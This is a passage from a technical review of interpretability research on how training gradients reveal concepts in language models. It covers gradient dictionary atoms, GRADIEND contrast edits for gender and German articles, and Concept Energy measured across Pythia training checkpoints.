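Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5: short factual answers (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting things into categories (0.614). In total, 43 atoms were above 0.1. Rosser regards most of the other 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

The readable atoms grouped documents by the type of task. Questions with one-word answers went into the same atom, whether they were about science, history or culture. Rosser takes this as a sign that gradients reflect how a model responds more than the topic. The training data may partly explain this grouping, since a collection of instructions contains many near-identical tasks on unrelated topics. Gradients also contain information about topics. Wang and colleagues found that texts with only a topic in common still influenced each other, and one of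 the components from Matena and Raffel was about losing weight.

Rosser tested five atoms by adding and subtracting their weight changes at five strengths. Each test had 100 questions, about 60 that invited the behaviour and about 40 neutral ones. Rosser used a simple text search to detect the behaviour, counting a response as a bulleted list, for example, if at least two lines began with a bullet mark. The table shows the percentage of responses with the behaviour before the change, and the highest and lowest percentages at any strength in either direction.

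| Atom | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The third behaviour, which Rosser calls "systematic refusal", is replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction leaves out the text it refers to. It is unrelated to refusing harmful requests. A strong enough change removed this reply completely, and the model answered "Okay." instead. The search recorded this as a fall from 50 percent to 0, although the new reply was no more useful. With the yes-or-no atom, large changes made the model incoherent, which would also lower the count, so the falls are weaker evidence than the rises.

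The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is the clearest result. A part of weight space that Rosser found without any labels was enough to produce a recognisable behaviour. The effect was not very specific, however. Only about 60 questions invited a list, so at least 34 or so of the 40 neutral ones must have received one too. Rosser also reports no comparison with random weight changes of the same size, which would matter most for interpreting the falls.

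### Why coherence did not predict steering

The bulleted-list and numbered-list atoms had the same coherence, but the first raised its behaviour by 61 percentage points and the second by 1. The yes-or-no atom was six times as coherent as either, but raised its behaviour by only 12 points. Rosser suggests that steering also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour, and attributes the result for numbered lists to a ceiling. Numbered lists started at 58 percent, but a ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because bulleted lists rose far above that level by spreading to the neutral questions, and numbered lists did not.

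Coherence measures how closely training gradients match in direction, while steering measures how a weight change affects behaviour. The effect of a small change depends on how much it overlaps with the gradient of the behaviour on the test questions, and on the size of that gradient. The gradients from twenty documents can therefore point in exactly the same direction even if moving the weights that way hardly affects the responses to new questions. The effects of large changes are harder to predict because the gradient is only a guide to what happens close to the current weights.

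How much a behaviour can increase also depends on its form. A model can put bullets in an answer to almost any question, but about 60 of the questions invited a yes or no, and few answers to the others could sensibly begin with either word. A rise to 51 percent was therefore most of the increase possible. High coherence may also partly reflect short, formulaic answers, since all the gradients in such a group come from a few similar tokens. With only five atoms tested, we cannot say whether the two measures are unrelated in general.

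### Concept or format?

A bulleted list is a concept in the broad sense used so far, since a packing list and a list of philosophers can both be bulleted without sharing a content word. But bulleted lists also nearly always have the same surface form, a bullet mark at the start of each line. Every such list in the training data produces error signals towards the same few tokens, and these signals could account for the whole atom. The separate atom for numbered lists supports this explanation, because we might expect one atom to cover both formats if the adapters had a single direction for the idea of a list.

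The "short factual answer" atom is harder to classify. The 139 documents that use it cover many subjects, so it does not depend on particular content words. However, factual answers in these documents also tend to be short. A researcher could separate the two properties with short answers that state no fact, such as a one-word rhyme, and with factual questions that need long answers.

The sparsity penalty can merge properties that often occur together. In the menu example, representing almond cake with separate atoms for "nuts" and "dessert" takes two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. A single "nut dessert" atom takes one coefficient of 1.41. If most nut dishes in the data are desserts, the combined atom lowers the penalty, and the dictionary may contain no atom for nuts alone.

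Grammar editing is a better candidate for an abstract concept, because the corrected words differ between documents. Three atoms covered it at different levels of coherence, which may reflect different kinds of sentence. Rosser did not steer with any of them. A text search like the ones for lists would not have been enough to judge the corrections, since that requires knowing whether each sentence is now grammatical.

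### Methods with misleading names

Two other methods decompose activations, although their names suggest they decompose gradients. Both build on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, much as Rosser's dictionary does for a gradient. The strength of each direction is called a latent.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, introduced "gradient sparse autoencoders", or g-SAEs. The network still takes in an activation and learns to reconstruct that activation. In a common design, only the highest-ranked latents stay active and the rest become zero. Olmo and colleagues changed the ranking from the latent's value z to

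z × (1 + β × |d · δ|)

where d is the latent's direction, δ is the error signal at that layer and β is a constant. A latent thus ranks higher if a change along its direction would affect the loss. The error signal helps to choose the latents, but the parameter gradient never enters.

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the similarly named GradSAE, which ranks the latents of an already trained autoencoder by multiplying each latent's value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. On questions that a model had answered correctly, setting the ten top-ranked latents to zero left 51 percent of the answers correct, compared with 92 percent when the ten were chosen by value alone. This is good evidence about which directions a model uses when it answers, but it does not show what the model would learn from an example.

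### Searching for subnetworks

Methods that decompose gradients are hard to check on real models because nobody knows the right answer. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) therefore tested their method on small networks whose structure they knew in advance. They were looking for subnetworks, which they define as directions in weight space that matter for only some inputs.

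Their gradients do not come from the training loss. For each input, they pick a second input at random and compute how the difference between the two outputs changes with each weight. The resulting gradient shows how to move the first output towards or away from the second, and it requires no correct answers. They then train two transformations. One turns a gradient into a strength for each subnetwork, and the other turns the strengths back into a gradient. Between the two, only the largest 10 percent of the strengths in a batch survive. Training minimises

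reconstruction error = |gradient − reconstructed gradient| / |gradient|

To keep the computation affordable, each subnetwork's weight matrices must have low rank.

The simplest test network was trained to reproduce five inputs after compressing them into two hidden neurons. The method found five subnetworks, one per input, and their directions were nearly parallel to the network's own. Another network computed ten mixtures of ten inputs, so the same weights served several inputs. Chrisman and colleagues again found one subnetwork per input, and the mixing coefficients they read off from the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). In a third network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five. The method was allowed eight subnetworks, but it used six for the six groups and left two unused.

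The hardest test was a network with four hidden layers that squared each of its five inputs. The reconstruction error was 32 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the network with ten mixtures, but each subnetwork still corresponded to one input. Moving the weights in a subnetwork's direction changed mainly the matching output. Very large moves began to change the other outputs too, but much less. In networks this simple, sorting gradients can therefore find the right directions, and these are effective and specific.

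Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They allowed 100 subnetworks and got a reconstruction error of 40 percent. Many of the subnetworks seemed to respond to set phrases. One mattered most for predicting "a" after "Once upon", and another for predicting "you" after "Thank". Some were more general, such as one that mattered after "the", where the words it affected most included "hospital", "couch", "swings" and "phone", depending on the story. Another affected which character's name came after "Lily and".

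These results are much weaker than those from the test networks. Chrisman and colleagues judged most of the subnetworks interpretable by reading their top examples, without a random comparison or a check that changed the language model's weights. They describe the results as preliminary. In an image classifier, the same method had a lower reconstruction error, at 23 percent, but many of its subnetworks were harder to interpret, so a decomposition can account for more of the gradient and still be less informative about concepts.

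Goodfire, an interpretability company, later reported scaling parameter decomposition to full language models with a method that tests the parts by removing them (ablation). That work splits up a model's finished weights, so it concerns the result of training rather than a single update.

Local loss landscape decomposition can also start from a concept. Chrisman and colleagues suggest replacing the random pairs of outputs with pairs that differ in one chosen behaviour, so that the gradient contains less that is unrelated to that behaviour.

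## Experiments that contrast gradients for a chosen concept

Sorting gradients finds whatever categories the data contain. Researchers who have a concept in mind can instead compute two gradients that differ only in that concept and subtract one from the other. Drechsel and Herbold (2025) did this for gender, race and religion in *GRADIEND*. Their group at the University of Passau has since applied the method to grammar and compared it with methods based on activations.

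### Two targets in one context

A contrast pair is one context with two alternative targets. For example, an experimenter can hide the word "she" in the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best she could" and compute the gradient twice with the same weights, once with "she" as the target and once with "he".

The formula for the error signal shows what subtraction removes. Its first part, the weighted average of all token embeddings, is the same for both targets, so it cancels:

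error signal for "she" − error signal for "he" = (embedding of "he") − (embedding of "she")

The activations are also the same, so in every weight matrix each token contributes the outer product of its activation and the difference between two error signals. A small step along the total difference raises the odds of "he" over "she", and a small step in the opposite direction lowers them.

Training on real text never uses the wrong target, but its updates can still contain this direction. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1. If the target is "she", the error signal is 0.1 × ("he" − "she"), where each word stands for its embedding. If the target is "he", it is −0.9 × ("he" − "she"). The two gradients lie along one line, and nine tenths of the difference between them comes from the "he" target, which training would not use. An ordinary step on the sentence moves the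 weights along the same line, but only a tenth as far as a step on the full difference. If "they" also has some probability, its embedding appears in the ordinary gradient but cancels out of the difference.

### One number between two long vectors

GRADIEND, short for "gradient encoder decoder", is a small network that takes in the gradient g for the true target and learns to output the contrast D, which is the true target's gradient minus the alternative's:

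h = tanh(W_e · g + b_e)

D ≈ h × W_d + b_d

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The vectors g, D, W_e, W_d and b_d have one entry for each weight under study, while h and b_e are single numbers. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The decoder receives information about a particular gradient only through h. For n weights, GRADIEND has 3n + 1 adjustable values, and training minimises the squared error between its output and D.

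In a sentence about Alice, D is the "she" gradient minus the "he" gradient, and in a sentence about Bob the order is reversed. The encoder's output h therefore has to depend on which pronoun was the target, and it usually settles near 1 for one gender and near −1 for the other. If h were exactly 1 or −1, the best W_d would be half the difference between the average contrast for women and the average contrast for men. So the decoder's direction is close to a plain average of contrasts.

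To edit a model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of h and add the decoder's output to the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (h × W_d + b_d)

The number α sets the strength. The edit covers all the weights except those of the final prediction layers.

The gender dataset contained 27,031 sentences from fiction in which a name determined the pronoun and no other word indicated the gender. Each sentence was filled with different names from a list of 1,398. The race and religion datasets used Wikipedia sentences with words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" swapped.

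### What the encoder can read

Drechsel and Herbold trained GRADIEND on seven models. Four fill in hidden words (BERT in two sizes, DistilBERT, and RoBERTa), and three predict the next word (GPT-2 and two versions of the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2). The table gives the correlation between h and the value it should have, averaged over the seven models. The second column adds neutral words, for which h should be 0.

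| Contrast | The two classes only | With neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Female, male | 0.978 | 0.875 |
| Asian, Black | 0.959 | 0.865 |
| Asian, White | 0.942 | 0.816 |
| Black, White | 0.947 | 0.847 |
| Christian, Jewish | 0.960 | 0.894 |
| Christian, Muslim | 0.922 | 0.842 |
| Jewish, Muslim | 0.948 | 0.893 |

The neutral words were unrelated targets, some from the same sentences and some from separate texts. None had appeared in GRADIEND's training, yet h mostly stayed near 0 for them. When only the two classes were compared, the Llama models had the weakest correlations on race and religion, with the lowest, 0.714, for Christian against Muslim. Including neutral words lowered that correlation to 0.600, and the larger BERT reached only 0.660 on gender. Drechsel and Herbold attribute the Llama results to the fact that those models tend to split words for race and religion into several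 tokens.

High correlations here show only that the two targets can be told apart from their gradients. A gradient computed with "she" as the target contains an error signal towards "she", so the encoder can succeed by detecting that one word. Drechsel and Herbold therefore also gave the trained encoders gradients for "woman" and "man", "girl" and "boy", "mother" and "father", and "daughter" and "son". In both BERT models and DistilBERT, h still separated the female words from the male ones, although more values fell near 0. The separation was weaker in GPT-2 and Llama. RoBERTa's encoder was specific to "she" and "he", even though it had reached a correlation of 1.000 on those pronouns.

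Training GRADIEND can also fail. When neutral words were included, the correlation was 0.08 in one of three runs on the smaller BERT and 0.71 in the other two. For gender, Drechsel and Herbold kept the best of three runs on each model.

### What the edit changes

The decoder was tested on 500 sentences with gender stereotypes, such as "My friend, [name], loves taking care of babies". Names had appeared in the training sentences, but never as targets. The table shows the total probability of all female names in the gap, followed by that of all male names, in percent.

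| Model | Original | Edited towards female | Edited towards male |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 41.3 / 53.8 | 94.8 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 94.0 |
| RoBERTa | 55.5 / 40.4 | 98.0 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 96.6 |
| GPT-2 | 2.8 / 8.9 | 27.0 / 6.1 | 12.3 / 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11.1 / 16.2 | 19.4 / 5.0 | 4.2 / 27.1 |

Drechsel and Herbold picked each edit from 240 combinations of h and α by its results on these same sentences, so the figures somewhat overstate the effects. But the effect in BERT is far too large for selection to explain. Its two edits used the same α and opposite values of h and had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not produce. BERT's accuracy at filling in neutral words fell only from 49.6 to 49.0 percent. This is good evidence that changing weights along a single direction is sufficient to change gendered outputs, including outputs that were never targets. The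 results in GPT-2 were less clean, as its edit "towards male" raised the probability of female names by more than that of male ones.

RoBERTa's results show that the decoder's direction can affect words the encoder doesn't respond to. The encoder was specific to "she" and "he", but the decoder's direction shifted names almost completely. The model probably already connects female names with "she", so pushing it towards one also pushes it towards the other, whether or not the encoder can detect the connection.

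The evidence that GRADIEND reduces bias, its original purpose, is weaker. Drechsel and Herbold ranked methods on two standard bias tests and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. For gender, the unedited models averaged 0.17 and GRADIEND averaged 0.46, the best result for any single method that changes weights. Combining it with a method that removes gender information from activations gave 0.88, the best result overall. But the models they deliberately made more female or more male also scored better than the unedited models, at 0.36 and 0.32, so a better rank on these tests does not reliably indicate a less biased model.

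Race and religion were harder. For race, the unedited models scored 0.44 and the three GRADIEND versions scored between 0.36 and 0.58. Two of the three also lost more than five points on a test of general language ability. For religion, the scores rose from 0.33 to between 0.42 and 0.44. Drechsel and Herbold think the difficulty is partly due to looser control of the data, since "Christian" can be a first name and "black" is often just a colour.

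### German articles as a test of abstraction

Gender in English pronouns involves so few words that the concept is hard to separate from the words that express it. German articles are a better test. English has one word for "the", but German has six singular forms. The form depends on the noun's grammatical gender and its case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence.

| | Nominative (subject) | Accusative (direct object) | Dative (indirect object) | Genitive (possessor) |
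|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" is masculine for a subject but feminine for an indirect object or a possessor. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used this ambiguity to test whether a model chooses articles from an internal representation of gender and case (the rule hypothesis) or relies on associations between particular articles and contexts (the memorisation hypothesis).

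Suppose GRADIEND learns a direction from masculine and feminine subjects, and a researcher uses it to push a model from "der" to "die". The edit might affect only masculine subjects. It might instead make the model treat nouns as feminine in general, in which case masculine indirect objects should change from "dem" to "der", and feminine ones should keep "der", which is already correct. Or it might swap one word for another, in which case "die" should become more likely wherever the model would have written "der", including before feminine indirect objects. Drechsel and colleagues call this last outcome spillover.

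The researchers built twelve sets of Wikipedia sentences, one for each combination of gender and case, and learned 19 directions in each of six models. The models often gave the correct article such a high probability that its gradient almost vanished, so the encoder received the gradient for the wrong article instead. The researchers also trained GRADIEND on sentences from the ten combinations outside each contrast, with a target difference of zero, to keep h at 0 for those sentences. They allowed only editing strengths that preserved 99 percent of the model's score on text without articles.

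The next table shows how much the probability of "die" rose, in percentage points, after an edit along the direction learned from subjects.

| Model | Masculine subject (trained) | Feminine indirect object | Feminine possessor | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
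| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Spillover to the feminine nouns was statistically significant in all six models, but its extent varied widely. Feminine indirect objects moved about two thirds as much as the masculine subjects in ModernGBERT, but less than a tenth as much in EuroBERT. Across all the articles, some changes followed the grammar and others followed the words. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models store German articles at least partly as memorised associations, not purely as rules.

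Llama, the largest model, may be an exception. It was the only one in which the probability of "der" before feminine indirect objects and possessors did not shift as expected from spillover, and Drechsel and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that larger models memorise less. The evidence is very weak, because the edit moved Llama by only 0.03 points even in the trained setting, and the standardised effect there (0.10) was smaller than on text without articles (0.12). Llama also processes text from left to right, without access to the noun that comes after an article, so the researchers had to attach a small extra classifier to choose the articles.

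They also compared the directions by taking the 1,000 weights with the largest entries in each W_d and counting how many each pair shared. Directions for the same two articles overlapped heavily, even when they came from different genders or cases. The highest overlap within each group, averaged over the six models, ranged from 75 percent for "das" and "des" to 90 percent for "der" and "dem". In a control group with different articles, it was 39 percent. Even that is far above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 weights from a model with 109 million would almost never share even one.

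Labelling errors add some noise. The researchers used software to label gender and case, and 83 percent of the labels were right in the 240 sentences they checked by hand.

### How much do the shared words explain?

Another possible explanation for the spillover and the overlap does not require memorisation. It is an inference from the algebra of a single update, not a finding of Drechsel and colleagues.

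The contrast between "der" and "die" produces the same difference between error signals at the output, whatever the noun's gender and case. Only the activations can distinguish one grammatical setting from another, and they always overlap because every setting requires an article. A layer that represented the grammar perfectly might have three entries, for "article due here", "masculine subject" and "feminine indirect object". A masculine subject would then give the activation (1, 1, 0) and a feminine indirect object (1, 0, 1). The contrast for masculine subjects would change the first and second rows of the weight matrix, and the contrast for feminine indirect objects would change the first and third rows in the same way. The two contrasts would therefore share half of their changed weights. By the transfer rule, an edit learned from masculine subjects would also push feminine indirect objects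 towards "die", half as strongly. Overlap and spillover can therefore occur even in a network that follows the grammatical rule without exception.

The training examples with a difference of zero do not prevent this. They teach the encoder to output 0 for other settings, but W_d still approximates the average contrast in the trained settings. GRADIEND's training does not measure the effect of adding that direction to the weights.

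The control group fits this explanation. Its four directions connect the feminine and neuter articles in the accusative and dative ("die", "das", "der" and "dem"). Any two of these directions have at most one article in common, while the directions in the other groups share both. Overlap therefore rises with the number of shared target words.

Still, the same control group is evidence against a strong gender component in the updates. The change from "die" to "das" and the change from "der" to "dem" both turn a feminine form into a neuter one. If a single gender direction dominated the updates, these two would overlap heavily even though they share no words. But the highest overlap in the group averaged only 39 percent, and theirs can be no higher. The German study is good evidence that contrasts of this kind depend more on particular words than on grammatical categories. It is much weaker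 evidence about whether the models have learned the rule, because even a model with perfect grammar could produce updates tied to particular words.

A more decisive experiment would be to learn one gender direction from several pairs of articles and then apply it to a pair left out of training. If training on "die" to "das" helped with "der" to "dem", shared target words could not be the reason.

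### Several words for one concept

In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) describe a sentiment experiment of roughly this design. Their software lets a researcher define each class by many target words. In sentences such as "The movie was [word]", the positive targets included "great" and "exciting", and the negative ones included "bad" and "sad". They split the data by word, so the test used sentiment words that had not been targets in training.

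In BERT, h separated the training words clearly and the new words less well but still visibly. A few words, such as "late", "sick" and "tired", came out less negative than the others. We would expect some generalisation, because averaging over many targets shrinks the part of the contrast that belongs to any one word. The result is better evidence for an abstract component than the pronoun correlations are, but the set of new words was small, and the test covered only the encoder, not the effect of an edit.

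Drechsel and Herbold also compared 45 contrasts in one multilingual model. Related contrasts generally shared more of their top 1,000 weights, and German contrasts between the same articles again overlapped strongly. The encoders linked "Muslim" with "Asian" and "Black", and with negative sentiment. Because the comparison had no null controls, they offer these associations only as hypotheses.

### Activations or gradients?

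A contrast pair can produce a contrast in activation space as well as in weight space. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (September 2026), Drechsel and Herbold compared activation values, activation gradients (the error signals at a layer) and parameter gradients. They built a direction from each in two ways, by averaging the contrasts and by training an encoder-decoder like GRADIEND. They tested all six methods on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion weights. The tasks ranged from gender and sentiment to the country a city belongs to and the value stored under a key in a short list.

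The detection score measures how well a method distinguishes the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. It is the lowest of up to four measures, so a high result on one cannot offset a low result on another. The intervention score is the average change in the target's probability, in percentage points, when a researcher strengthens or weakens the concept. As in the German study, an edit had to preserve 99 percent of the model's general language score.

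The table averages the results that Drechsel and Herbold list for five of the models on eight of the tasks. The last row is for an ordinary probe whose weights are used as a steering direction.

| Signal | How the direction is made | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values | Average contrast | 93.8 | 5.5 |
| Activation values | Encoder-decoder | 74.4 | 6.2 |
| Activation gradients | Average contrast | 87.7 | 12.5 |
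| Activation gradients | Encoder-decoder | 81.8 | 8.9 |
| Parameter gradients | Average contrast | 87.3 | 14.1 |
| Parameter gradients | Encoder-decoder (GRADIEND) | 78.9 | 11.0 |
| Activation values | Probe | 95.5 | 3.5 |

Activation values detected concepts best, and parameter gradients changed behaviour best. The probe had the highest detection score but the lowest intervention score, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily change behaviour well. Plain averages of parameter gradients also beat GRADIEND on both measures, which is less surprising if GRADIEND's decoder mainly approximates such an average.

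The averages combine models with very different results. For gender in Gemma-2-2B, the average parameter gradient changed the target's probability by 43.9 points, while the average activation contrast changed it by 2.2. In Mistral-7B, activation values had a larger effect than gradients, at 37.6 points against 24.9. For the language of a text, none of the six methods changed the probability by more than 1.4 points in any of the five models.

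With averaged contrasts, using activation gradients instead of activation values raised the intervention score by 7.0 points, and switching to parameter gradients added only 1.6 more. Activation gradients therefore gave about four fifths of the total gain without any change to the weights, but this depends on choosing a good layer. When Drechsel and Herbold used all layers at once, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activation values, while parameter gradients still gave the strongest interventions.

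The comparison is not entirely even, because the methods take their signals from different positions in the text. Before the model reads "she" or "he", its activations are identical for both targets, so activation-based methods can only contrast activations once the model has read the word. This makes detection easier, because those activations contain the word itself, but steering has to act before the model writes the word. Gradients avoid this problem because the target enters through the loss. To see how much position matters, Drechsel and Herbold used sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without contrast pairs. Choosing the direction from activations just before the target raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5, still well below the gradient methods. Position may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

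### Does the concept sit in the parameter gradient?

A gradient's success at changing behaviour is partly guaranteed by its definition. For one sentence, the contrast is the direction in which a small step of a given length most changes the odds of "he" over "she". The experiments also show that an average over many sentences works on new ones, so contrasts from different sentences must point in partly similar directions. However, most of the tests measured only the effect on the next word, often with the same target words as in training, so shared error signals could explain much of this similarity.

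The results for activation gradients narrow the claim further. In the outer-product formula, the error signal describes how a layer's output should change, and the activation determines which inputs the change will affect. If the error signal alone provides most of the steering effect, then these methods mostly identify the change in output and reveal much less about which weights store it. Adding a gender direction to the weights can produce similar results to adding a vector to the activations of a single layer.

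Contrast experiments support the claim that the parameter gradient contains a direction sufficient to change gendered outputs. They don't show that it is the only one, or that a model needs it to learn about gender. Drechsel and Herbold took their gradients from finished models, where most of the contrast usually comes from the wrong pronoun. A model early in training would give both pronouns similar probabilities, so its gradients for the right pronoun would be much larger than a finished model's.

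## Evidence from checkpoints of a pretraining run

Gradients from a finished model cannot show when it learned a concept, so several research groups use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most of this work uses the Pythia models, whose public checkpoints run from step 0 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, researchers can compute new gradients or look for concepts in the activations and weights.

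*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive the training loss is to a chosen concept at each checkpoint. Its score, Concept Energy, combines a probe for the concept with the error signals that pass back through the model.

### How Concept Energy works

The researchers first train a separate linear probe for each layer and checkpoint. The directions the probe uses define the concept's subspace. A probe that sorts words into C classes gives C − 1 directions, and a probe that predicts a single number gives one. Part of speech has 16 classes, so its subspace has 15 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in the smaller model's full activation space.

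Next, the researchers run ordinary text through the checkpoint and compute the error signal δ at N tokens. They summarise these signals in a matrix called the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

G = (1/N) × sum over tokens of (outer product of δ with itself)

For a direction u of length 1, u · (G × u) is the average square of the error signals' components along u. If it is large, small changes to the activation along u often affect the loss. Adding up these values over the concept's subspace, and dividing by the total for the whole activation space, gives the concept's share:

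share = (average squared length of the part of δ inside the subspace) / (average squared length of δ)

In an activation space of d dimensions, a random subspace with k directions captures k/d of the total on average. A score called Optimization Engagement compares the concept's share with this baseline:

engagement = log₂(share / (k/d))

An engagement of 0 matches the random average, and each extra unit means a doubling. To correct for memorised words, the researchers subtract the engagement of a probe trained on a control task:

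Concept Energy = engagement for the concept − engagement for the control

Suppose activations have four entries, the concept's direction is the first entry, and two tokens have the error signals (2, 2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0, 2). The squared entries sum to 16, and the first entries contribute 8 of that, so the concept's share is one half. This is twice the quarter that a random direction would capture on average, so the engagement is log₂ 2 = 1. If the control probe's direction is the second entry, its share is 4/16 and its engagement is 0. The Concept Energy is therefore 1.

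When the concept and control subspaces have the same number of directions, the random baseline cancels out in the subtraction, so Concept Energy is the logarithm of the ratio of the concept's share of the squared error signal to the control's share. In Pythia-410M, the median from step 64 onwards was 0.38 for part of speech, which means the concept's directions captured about 30 percent more of the signal than the control's. The median was 1.01 for how common a token is, or about twice the control's share, and 0.08 for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, or about 6 percent more.

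### Does the energy peak come first?

Wang and colleagues studied two models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. The step count roughly doubled from each checkpoint to the next, except at the last. The 12 concepts were five word statistics, four grammatical properties and three kinds of meaning, such as whether a name belongs to a person, an organisation or a place. They took the error signals from up to eight tokens in each of 1,000 text passages.

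The researchers expected the loss to become sensitive to a concept before the concept became much easier to decode. In each layer, they compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the interval in which the probe's selectivity rose fastest on a logarithmic time scale. They then averaged over layers, giving more weight to those with higher energy, and treated two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. Part of speech was an exception in both models, as the peak coincided with the fastest rise in selectivity in Pythia-410M and came slightly after it in Pythia-1B.

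The result depends heavily on how one dates the energy event. The table shows for how many concepts this event came before, at the same time as, or after the fastest rise in selectivity.

| Energy event | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 before, 1 together, 0 after | 9 before, 2 together, 1 after |
| Highest value | 8 before, 2 together, 2 after | 7 before, 3 together, 2 after |
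| Half of the total energy reached | 4 before, 5 together, 3 after | 4 before, 5 together, 3 after |

Choosing the first peak favours an early date when a curve has several, as about 45 percent of the single-layer curves did. The order of the peak and the fastest rise was least clear for the concepts whose curves most consistently had a single peak. Part of speech had one peak in every layer of both models, but in Pythia-1B that peak came after the fastest rise in 13 of 16 layers. For a word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, 22 of the 24 layers in Pythia-410M had a single peak, and the peak coincided with the fastest rise in 19 layers. For two other grammatical concepts, the control probe outscored the real one at every checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about their timing. The study therefore gives good evidence that the loss is sensitive to many of these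 concepts early in training, but only modest evidence for a general order of events.

One possible flaw is that the same probe defines both the subspace and the decodability curve. To check, the researchers trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each half of the data, then measured energy with one and decodability with the other. The timing hardly changed. They also found that subtracting the control matters. With one sixty-fourth of the usual training data, the probe's peak engagement was about three times as high, but its peak Concept Energy was only 6 percent higher.

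### Differences between layers

Nearly all the concepts had higher Concept Energy in the early layers, and most had a single clear peak there. Token frequency differed in the deep layers, where its energy had almost no early peak but rose in the middle or later part of training and stayed high.

These results do not contradict the influence studies that mostly pointed to the middle layers. Concept Energy is a proportion of the error signal within one layer, so it does not show which layer's weights changed most. A concept could make up a large share of a weak signal in one layer and a small share of a much stronger signal in another.

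### Comparisons with behaviour

Wang and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. Their probe used the activation just before a verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, in sentences with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, rose fastest around step 1,414.

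The delay may have less to do with learning agreement than it seems. The probe and the behavioural test used different sentences. Also, guessing from only the last word before the verb gave 84.7 percent accuracy, and the probe surpassed that only after roughly 1,000 steps. Its earlier improvement may therefore have come partly from the last word rather than the subject.

The model's output matrix provides another explanation for the delay. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the final activation of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 for the words "The keys to the cabinet". The activation favoured "is" with that checkpoint's own output matrix, but "are" with the output matrix from the end of training. The activation already contained the necessary information, but the model could not yet turn it into the right word. The paper also found that the output matrices of three Pythia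 models reorganise between about 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training (roughly steps 570 to 1,570). The jump in agreement accuracy at step 1,414 falls within that period.

They then tested the explanation by training small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate made the output matrix develop earlier and shortened the delay between information becoming decodable and the model expressing it, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the result is causal evidence that the time at which a behaviour appears can depend on the output matrix as well as on when the model learned the concept.

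### What the score leaves out

Concept Energy uses only one of the two factors in the parameter gradient, the error signals on activations. If the activations coming into a weight matrix change while the error signals along a noun direction stay the same, the weight update changes but the Concept Energy at that layer does not. The score also leaves out the optimiser and uses a fixed sample of text instead of the batches that trained the model.

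The formula also counts only the loss on the token immediately after each position. In training, the error signal at a token includes that token's effect on later predictions, because attention carries information forward. Whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural may matter most for a verb several words later, and Concept Energy omits that effect.

Earlier work used the AGOP to study weights, but with gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. According to *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), the AGOP at a layer's input is proportional to the layer's feature matrix, WᵀW, which describes how strongly the weights respond to each input direction. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact relation for networks that have finished training with weight decay,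 which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

WᵀW = −(1/(n × λ)) × sum over examples of (outer product of the error signal and the activation)

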